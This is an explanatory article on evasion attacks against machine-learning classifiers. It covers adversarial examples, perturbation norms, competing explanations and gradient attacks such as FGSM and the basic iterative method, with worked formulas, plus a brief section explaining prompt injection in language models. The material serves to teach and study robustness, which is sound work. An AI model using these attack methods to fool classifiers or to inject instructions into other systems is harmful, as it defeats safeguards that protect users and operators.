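# Evasion attacks on classification models, and when testing for them is a high priority

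## Classifiers, adversarial examples and evasion attacks

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into "spam" and "not spam", and a self-driving car's vision system sorts pictures of road signs into classes such as stop signs, yield signs and speed limits. An evasion attack alters an input so that an already trained classifier misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The best-known adversarial examples are photographs that a person cannot tell from the originals but that the classifier puts in a plainly wrong class.

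Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that this practice assumes test inputs come from the same source as the training data and that nobody has chosen them to cause errors. Attackers look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so high accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

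### From input to class

An input reaches the classifier as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an image these are the brightness values of the pixels. For an email they might be a 1 or a 0 for each word in a vocabulary, depending on whether the message contains it. From these numbers the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

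pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₖ))

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. With two classes, only the difference between the two logits matters, so a single score s is enough. The probability of class 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and the classifier predicts class 1 whenever s is above zero.

Here is a classifier small enough to work through by hand. It takes three input values, multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), and adds a constant, the bias, of −0.6:

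s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.6

For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.4. That gives class 1 a probability of about 0.60, so the classifier predicts class 1. Suppose this prediction is correct.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. In the example, it is the plane where 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 0.6. In a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of such sums with a nonlinear step after each, the boundary is a complicated surface in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot distinguish this learned boundary from the task's own boundary, which would separate real stop signs from real yield signs. Training only approximates the task's boundary, because the examples and the family of models are limited and the fitting is imperfect.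 Adversarial examples are inputs that fall between the two boundaries.

Attackers need two more quantities. The first is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is for a given input and correct class. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. If class 0 were correct, it would be about 0.91.

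A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the numbers it depends on changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which input values to raise or lower and how much each one matters. For a linear classifier like the one above, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5), for every input. The gradient of the loss at (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) is that list multiplied by p − 1, or roughly (−0.80, 0.40, −0.20). Lowering x₁ a little therefore raises the loss about twice as much as raising x₂ by the same amount. A neural network needs more arithmetic, but its gradient with respect to the input can be computed one layer at a time using the chain rule of calculus.

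### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f(x) for the class that the model predicts and c(x) for the true class, and take an input x that the model gets right. An adversarial example is an input x + δ such that

- the perturbation δ is small: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget;
- the true class has not changed: c(x + δ) = c(x);
- the predicted class is wrong: f(x + δ) ≠ c(x).

A computer can check the size of δ and the prediction. The condition on the true class is harder to check because nobody has a formula for c, which is why a classifier is needed. Without this condition, the definition would also cover changes that alter the true class. In an example from Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, someone paints a yield symbol over a stop sign. A good model should classify the result as "yield", so this is not an attack. For malware, the equivalent condition is that the altered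 file still runs and does its damage.

Research on images mostly uses the budget ε in place of the true-class condition, on the assumption that a person will still see the same object if the change is small enough. This convention can fail. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. In one variant of the attack, they pushed the altered image towards the look of genuine 7s. The result stayed within the budget and fooled the classifier, but they described it as resembling a mixture of a 3 and a 7, so it is not obvious that its true class is still "3".

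Published definitions of adversarial examples differ in how they treat the model's confidence and the size of the change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes small, deliberately worst-case perturbations that lead to a wrong answer given with high confidence. The formal definition above doesn't require confidence, so a score barely on the wrong side of zero is enough. Attackers may want a larger margin. Biggio and colleagues note that a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly, so their attacker lowers the score as far as the budget allows. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an adversarial example as a modified input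 that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, with no limit on the size of the modification.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Small" needs a measure, and a measure of this kind is a norm. Research on evasion relies mainly on these:

- **L0** counts how many input values changed, by whatever amount.
- **L2** is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and the altered input: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
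- **L∞** is the largest change to any single value.

In the earlier three-input classifier, lowering x₁ from 0.5 to 0.25 is the perturbation (−0.25, 0, 0). Its L0 size is 1, and its L2 and L∞ sizes are both 0.25. It lowers the score from 0.4 to −0.1, which flips the prediction to class 0. The perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, 0) has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of about 0.14 and an L∞ size of 0.1. It lowers the score only to 0.1, so the prediction does not change. The first perturbation is smaller than the second by L0 but larger by L2 and L∞.

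The choice of norm therefore determines what kind of attack the budget permits. On an image, an L0 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, while an L∞ budget lets them change every pixel, but only slightly. Biggio and colleagues used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because in their study of PDF files it equalled the number of keywords the attacker had to add. They argue that the measure should follow the attacker's real effort or cost. This is sensible advice, though a pixel norm is a poor measure of the effort of putting a sticker on a road sign.

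### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class the attacker has chosen, for instance if it reads a stop sign as a yield sign. With only two classes there is no difference. "Targeted" has a second meaning in older work. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, Biggio and Roli (2017) call an attack targeted when it concerns particular samples, such as those of one user, and "error-specific" when it aims at a chosen class. From here on, "targeted" always means aimed at a chosen class.

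Attacks also vary in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute any gradient. In a black-box attack, they see at most the outputs, which may be probabilities or just the final class. Many attacks fall in between and are called grey-box. For example, the attacker may know the type of model but not its weights. Biggio and Roli call the white-, grey- and black-box levels perfect, limited and zero knowledge, and some security guidance uses their terms.

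Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers assume it because it gives the worst case. A classifier that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less. The term "zero knowledge" is somewhat exaggerated because, as Biggio and Roli observe, an attacker at least knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data its developers trained it on. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes the classifier can detect. For example, some malware detectors run a program and monitor its behavior, so padding the file with code that never executes doesn't affect their output.

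### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

Evasion is one of several ways to make a model misbehave, which differ in what the attacker can alter. An evasion attack changes the input at the time of use and leaves the model as it was, while a poisoning attack changes the training process, most often the training data, so that the resulting model is faulty. A spammer who adds harmless words to a message to get it past a filter is carrying out an evasion attack. A spammer who gets mislabelled messages into the filter's training data is carrying out a poisoning attack, which can also make the filter misclassify messages that the spammer never touched. Backdoor attacks combine the two methods. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, then later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues describe these as the only attacks in the literature that need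 control of both training and test data.

Prompt injection is an attack on generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content. A large language model receives its developer's instructions and any outside material, such as an email it has to summarise, through a single channel. An attacker can therefore write instructions into the material, and the model may follow them. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes a user's text as a command. Prompt injection and evasion are easily confused because both work through the input at the time of use. But a prompt injection need not involve a true class or a wrong one, and no budget limits how much the attacker can change the input; the malicious text can be long and in plain English. Security guidance uses this difference to rank tests for different kinds of system.

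### From spam filters to neural networks

Before researchers had a theory of evasion, spammers were already evading classifiers by misspelling incriminating words and padding their messages with innocent ones. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this as a formal game between a filter and an adversary who knows exactly how the filter works. The filter used naive Bayes, the standard method at the time, which adds up a contribution from each word much as the three-input example adds up its terms. The adversary looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold.

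On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the filter at its strictest setting missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody had tampered with them. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the adversary replaced words with synonyms, which mostly preserves the sales pitch. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that used advance knowledge of the word-adding strategy, and it missed only 93 spam messages under that attack. When the filter and the adversary took turns adapting, they never settled on fixed strategies. The filter stopped treating words that spammers overused as evidence of legitimate mail, so spammers dropped them, and the filter then began treating them as evidence of legitimate mail again.

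Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real spammers do not know the filter's weights. Their attacker could only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked, which makes this an early black-box attack. They trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and gave the attacker one spam message, one legitimate message and a dictionary of 23,000 English words. In the median successful run, the attacker got the spam past the naive Bayes filter with 23 word changes and past the maximum entropy filter with 10. The median number of test messages was about 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to about 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more word changes. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of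 those against maximum entropy, the attack never found a first word that made a difference, and the medians exclude those runs.

These early attacks exploited the simple form of linear classifiers. In 2013 two groups independently found a more general method, which was to follow the gradient. Biggio and colleagues came to it from computer security. They mainly tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files. These detectors count how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurs in a file. Removing keywords tends to break the file, so the attacker could only add them. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack added the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword's count reached a cap, then moved on to the next.

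In the same experiment, neural networks held up much better at first, but only because of a weakness in the attack. Far from the decision boundary, the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the search no useful direction. When the researchers added a term that pushed the file to resemble legitimate ones, the attack worked on neural networks too.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied how image classifiers represent what they have learned, not how spammers or malware authors evade detection. They used a standard optimisation method to search for the smallest L2 change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong class. They had expected tiny changes to leave the prediction unchanged, but they found what they named "adversarial examples" for every image they tried, on every network they studied.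 For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is under two steps on the usual 256-level scale.

This work made the subject famous, and many later papers date the field from it. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception and trace the field to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005. They are right that the spam papers came first, but the image results added something new. While everyone expected spammers to attack spam filters, hardly anyone had expected that a network which recognised objects so well could make mistakes because of a change people could barely see.

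Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether random noise would have the same effect. On handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits barely readable to a person, but the classifier still classified 51% of them correctly.

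## Why a small change in the input can change the predicted class

Random noise does less damage than a much smaller adversarial perturbation, so the direction of a change must matter far more than its size. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for why such directions exist and why attackers can easily find one from almost any starting image. It also has to account for the stranger fact that an image altered to fool one network often fools other networks that share only its task.

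Researchers first suspected that deep networks are so nonlinear that they misclassify inputs in scattered regions between the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Others have since proposed competing explanations, but none is generally accepted.

### Many small changes that add up

Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 input values, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and gives one input a score of +5, which means class 1 with a probability of about 0.993. An attacker changes every value by 0.06, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, so the L∞ size of the perturbation is only 0.06. Each change lowers the score by just 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 6, to −1, and the classifier switches to class 0.

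Now suppose the attacker chooses the direction of each move at random. About half the moves raise the score and largely cancel the others, so the score typically shifts by 0.006 × √1,000, or about 0.19, and stays close to 5. To shift it by 5 with random directions, the attacker would have to move each value by about 1.6, which is more than the range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1.

In general, with n inputs, weights of size m and a change of ε to each input, the aligned shift is εmn and the random shift is about εm√n. The aligned shift is therefore about √n times as large. This factor is about 32 in the example and nearly 390 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values.

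Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear pieces because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along one adversarial direction and found that the logits changed almost linearly and the prediction stayed wrong over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors lie in scattered pockets. The near-linearity also explains why an attack can succeed in a single step, as in their fast gradient sign method.

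Their control experiments mostly fit the linear account too. A network trained on images with added random noise still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Averaging twelve separately trained networks didn't help much, so the quirks of individual networks are not the main cause. They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored reference point and so is much less linear. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

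The linear account is incomplete. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples lie where the model is not locally linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. The account also doesn't explain why training would produce a classifier that depends on so many weak signals, only what an attacker can do with 1,000 small weights once they are there.

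### Patterns that people do not perceive

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the problem to patterns in the data that do predict the class but are too faint or too strange for people to notice. Training rewards accuracy, so a network can learn to rely on a faint texture that predicts "cat" as well as ears and tails do. An attacker can then change the predicted class by reversing that texture while leaving the ears intact.

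The definitions assume two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of each input.
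- A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but loses or reverses that link under attack.

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. The researchers took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and chose a wrong target class for each image. They changed each image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the altered images look like normal photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

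In one version, they chose the targets at random. In the other, each class's target was always the next class, so every bird had the label "cat". They repeated both versions on nine broad classes of images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
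| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The lower result, 43.7%, is more informative because a network that had learned from the visible content of the fixed-target set would label test birds "cat" and score below chance. To do better, the network must have relied on patterns that the perturbations added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

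Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered test images and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%. Changing only the data made the network much more robust, but still far less robust than adversarial training, which gave 82.48% accuracy under the same attack.

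The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A linear model restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target set, so some leakage occurs. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but the published figure for that set is 63.3%, which makes the leakage look more serious. On the fixed-target set, the same model reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that set.

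In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. Wallace therefore regards the main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from errors. But Wallace's images were unaltered, so the useful information must lie in which wrong label each one received. Ilyas and colleagues assigned labels at random or by a fixed rule, so the information in their sets has to be in the altered pixels.

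*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) limits the theory more than any other reply. Nakkiran changed the attack so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the correct one. The resulting images fooled the intended network 99.3% of the time. But when he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network scored only 2.8% on the original test set, compared with 33.2% for images from a standard attack. These perturbations exploited errors specific to one network and contained no useful information about the classes.

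Nakkiran also built a data set with no fragile patterns to learn. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.9 on this task. Once a deep network had been trained until it memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. Early in training, before it had memorised them, the network was robust.

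Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from non-robust features, only that fixing the bugs would not make the problem go away. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than their title suggests. Nakkiran's objection to their definition also still holds. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile feature that agrees with it on all real data, so every data set has "non-robust features" in the formal sense. The evidence for the theory comes from the experiments, which even initially sceptical commentators replicated and extended, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes.

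### The geometry of high-dimensional spaces

Other explanations are based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and apply regardless of the classifier's particular weights or features. In such a space, if a classifier makes any errors at all, almost every input may be close to a misclassified one.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) studied this with an artificial task. A classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on, where the spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack confined to the spheres still found errors. These were on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

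They proved that any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, however it works, has an average distance to the nearest error of at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are farthest from typical points when they form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a cap covering even 1% of the surface has to reach nearly that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only doubles it, to about 0.21.

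This explains how a classifier can have excellent test accuracy and still be vulnerable almost everywhere. Photographs may not behave like points on a sphere, however, so Gilmer and colleagues checked the result on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that covered 1% of the digits, with an average distance to the nearest error of 6.59. For an ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. The network could have been about five times as robust, so geometry did not cause most of its weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

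Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument from spheres to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier assigns a class to at most half of all possible images. Then a random image from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

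Here U is the highest density the class reaches, divided by the density it would have if its images were spread evenly over all possible images. If they are spread evenly, U is 1, and a budget of ε = 1 gives a probability above 99.97%. That budget is small compared with the distance between opposite corners of the space of CIFAR-10 images, which is about 55.

Real photographs occupy a very thin part of the space, which makes U large, and once U passes about 3,400 the formula guarantees nothing at ε = 1. If the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. The result is also weak for the L∞ norm. At 8/255, a common L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, the formula gives a number below zero even when U is 1. The theorem also need not hold for a classifier that can answer "don't know", though an attacker could then push images into that answer.

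Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone does not make images easy to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the budget grows in proportion to the image. Enlarged digits with 3,136 values were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. They attribute this to photographs being more varied, which makes them less concentrated and so lowers U.

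More recently, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the region of inputs that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. They then measured the region's dimension, which is the number of directions the samples spread out in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Most of the samples look like noise to a person. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the region for a string of gibberish had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

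If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, a picture of a dog is probably close to it. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust still had about 250 dimensions. This correlation is informative, but it is partly a result of the method. When a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a short step, so the samples keep most of the spread of the random noise they started from. Their simplified mathematical model also doesn't explain how small the changes in real attacks are. In the model, a random point gets to within an L2 distance of about 7 of a full-dimensional region, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.7.

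### Features that share directions inside the network

Superposition offers a mechanism inside the network itself. A network represents features as directions in the space of its internal values, and it can store more features than that space has dimensions if it lets the directions overlap. The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads feature j as

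aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the sum of their contributions stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, choosing the signs so that their contributions add up. This is the same as the linear argument, but with features instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they adjusted the data to produce more superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, superposition fell. They could test only the second effect on a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody knows how to directly adjust superposition in it. They also had to measure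 superposition indirectly, by how accurately a separate model could reconstruct the network's internal values from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, as the theory predicts. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but their evidence establishes only that it could be one of several.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derived the best attack on a small network from the overlaps between its features. A standard gradient attack found perturbations in nearly the same direction as the derived ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, so that no features had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

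In image classifiers, overlap between the final class directions predicts attacks better when the network has to compress the classes more tightly. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed CIFAR-10's ten classes through a two-dimensional layer, the overlaps predicted the pattern of attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Attacks on the wider network still worked, so this overlap cannot be the only cause of vulnerability. The researchers therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

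Ilyas and colleagues attribute a pattern's fragility to how it appears in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features share its direction. Widening their small network removed the vulnerability without any change to the task, which supports their argument. But the mislabelled-image experiment worked even when the new network had a different architecture from the one attacked, so the data must matter as well.

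### Why one example fools several models

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs transfer between models because the models learn similar weights. Networks trained on the same task end up with roughly the weights of a linear classifier for that task, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with the others'. To test this, they gave adversarial digits that fooled a deep network to a linear model and an RBF network. When the linear model also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network got a digit wrong, it did so 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour therefore seems to explain much of the agreement, but not all of it.

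In the non-robust features explanation, models learn the same fragile patterns from the data and fail when an attacker reverses them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with one network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's altered attack supports the same link. A new network trained on its images learned almost nothing about the real classes, and under an L2 budget the images fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack.

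Superposition also offers an explanation of when an attack on one model will work on another. In toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, correlations between features influenced how networks arranged them. When the features were independent, networks with different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the features were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features were correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

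The geometric results do much less to explain why the same adversarial example can fool different models. They show that every model has errors near most inputs, but two models could have those errors in completely different directions. Similar training data is a better explanation. An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier may therefore still be able to prepare adversarial examples on another model trained for the same task.

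## Gradient attacks within a fixed perturbation budget

An attacker with white-box access does not need a second model, because they can follow the gradient of the target's own loss. The best-known attacks of this kind fix the budget ε in advance and look for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss and y is the correct class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats most earlier attacks as attempts to solve this same problem, and says they differ mainly in how close they get to the maximum.

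The attacker wants the model to predict a wrong class, but the predicted class stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary, so it can't be used to decide how to change the input. Gradient attacks instead increase the loss, which changes gradually with every input value. If the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. With k classes, if the loss is above ln k, the correct class has a probability of less than 1/k, so another class must have a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

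### A single step

Close to the original input, the loss is roughly linear. If g is its gradient with respect to the input, then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot change the first term, so they maximise the rest. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

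x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

To first order, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The whole attack takes one gradient computation.

In the three-input classifier, the gradient of the loss at (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) is roughly (−0.80, 0.40, −0.20). With ε = 0.15, FGSM lowers x₁ and x₃ by 0.15 and raises x₂ by 0.15, which gives (0.35, 0.35, 0.25). The new score is

2(0.35) − 0.35 + 0.5(0.25) − 0.6 = −0.125

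The original score was 0.4, so the prediction flips from class 1 to class 0. The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.76, slightly more than the 0.72 that the linear approximation predicts, because the loss rises faster as the score falls. The smallest L∞ budget that flips the prediction for this input is 0.4 / 3.5, or about 0.114, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights.

An L∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, so moving x₃ by the full 0.15 doesn't reduce how far x₁ can move. The attacker can therefore use only the sign of the gradient and move both equally, even though x₁ affects the score four times as much as x₃. If the attacker instead moved the features in proportion to the gradient, with the largest change still 0.15, the perturbation would be (−0.15, 0.075, −0.0375), the score would fall only to about 0.006, and the prediction would still be class 1.

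Under an L2 budget, every extra change does use up some of the budget, and the best single step is proportional to the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this as the Fast Gradient L2 method. In the example, the method lowers the score by about 2.29ε, so an L2 budget of 0.175 is enough to flip the prediction. This is smaller than the FGSM perturbation above, which has an L2 size of 0.26.

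For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss as if the chosen wrong class t were correct, then moves to reduce it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

### Early results with FGSM

The most famous adversarial example comes from FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with ε = 0.007, which is about one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The change turned a panda into a "gibbon" as far as the classifier was concerned, and a person cannot see it. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the image. A single picture says little about how often the attack works, but the same paper also reports error rates over whole test sets:

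| Data | Classifier | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Single-layer softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

The budgets in the table are much larger than the one used for the panda image. On MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.25 lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range, which is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is hard to compare with later ones because the researchers rescaled the images first, so it is not a tenth of the brightness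 range.

FGSM also raised the error rate of a logistic regression model, a linear classifier, from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. No other perturbation within the budget raises the loss of such a model more than FGSM's does. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, and the attacker does not know in advance how closely.

### Repeating the step

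A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. By the time every pixel of an image has moved by ε, the gradient may have changed sign for many of them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

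The clip function moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit and keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. They called this the basic iterative method, also known as iterative FGSM. Their step size α was one brightness level out of 256. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. These steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, but they take 10 or 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

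ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To cause more serious mistakes, a targeted version of the attack aims for the class the network considers least likely for the image, so a dog might be classified as an airplane.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested these attacks on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, using 50,000 images. A single FGSM step roughly halved the accuracy at ε = 2, and raising ε to 32 lowered it little further. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero, largely because the added noise made the images unrecognisable to people as well. The iterative attacks made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often at moderate budgets.

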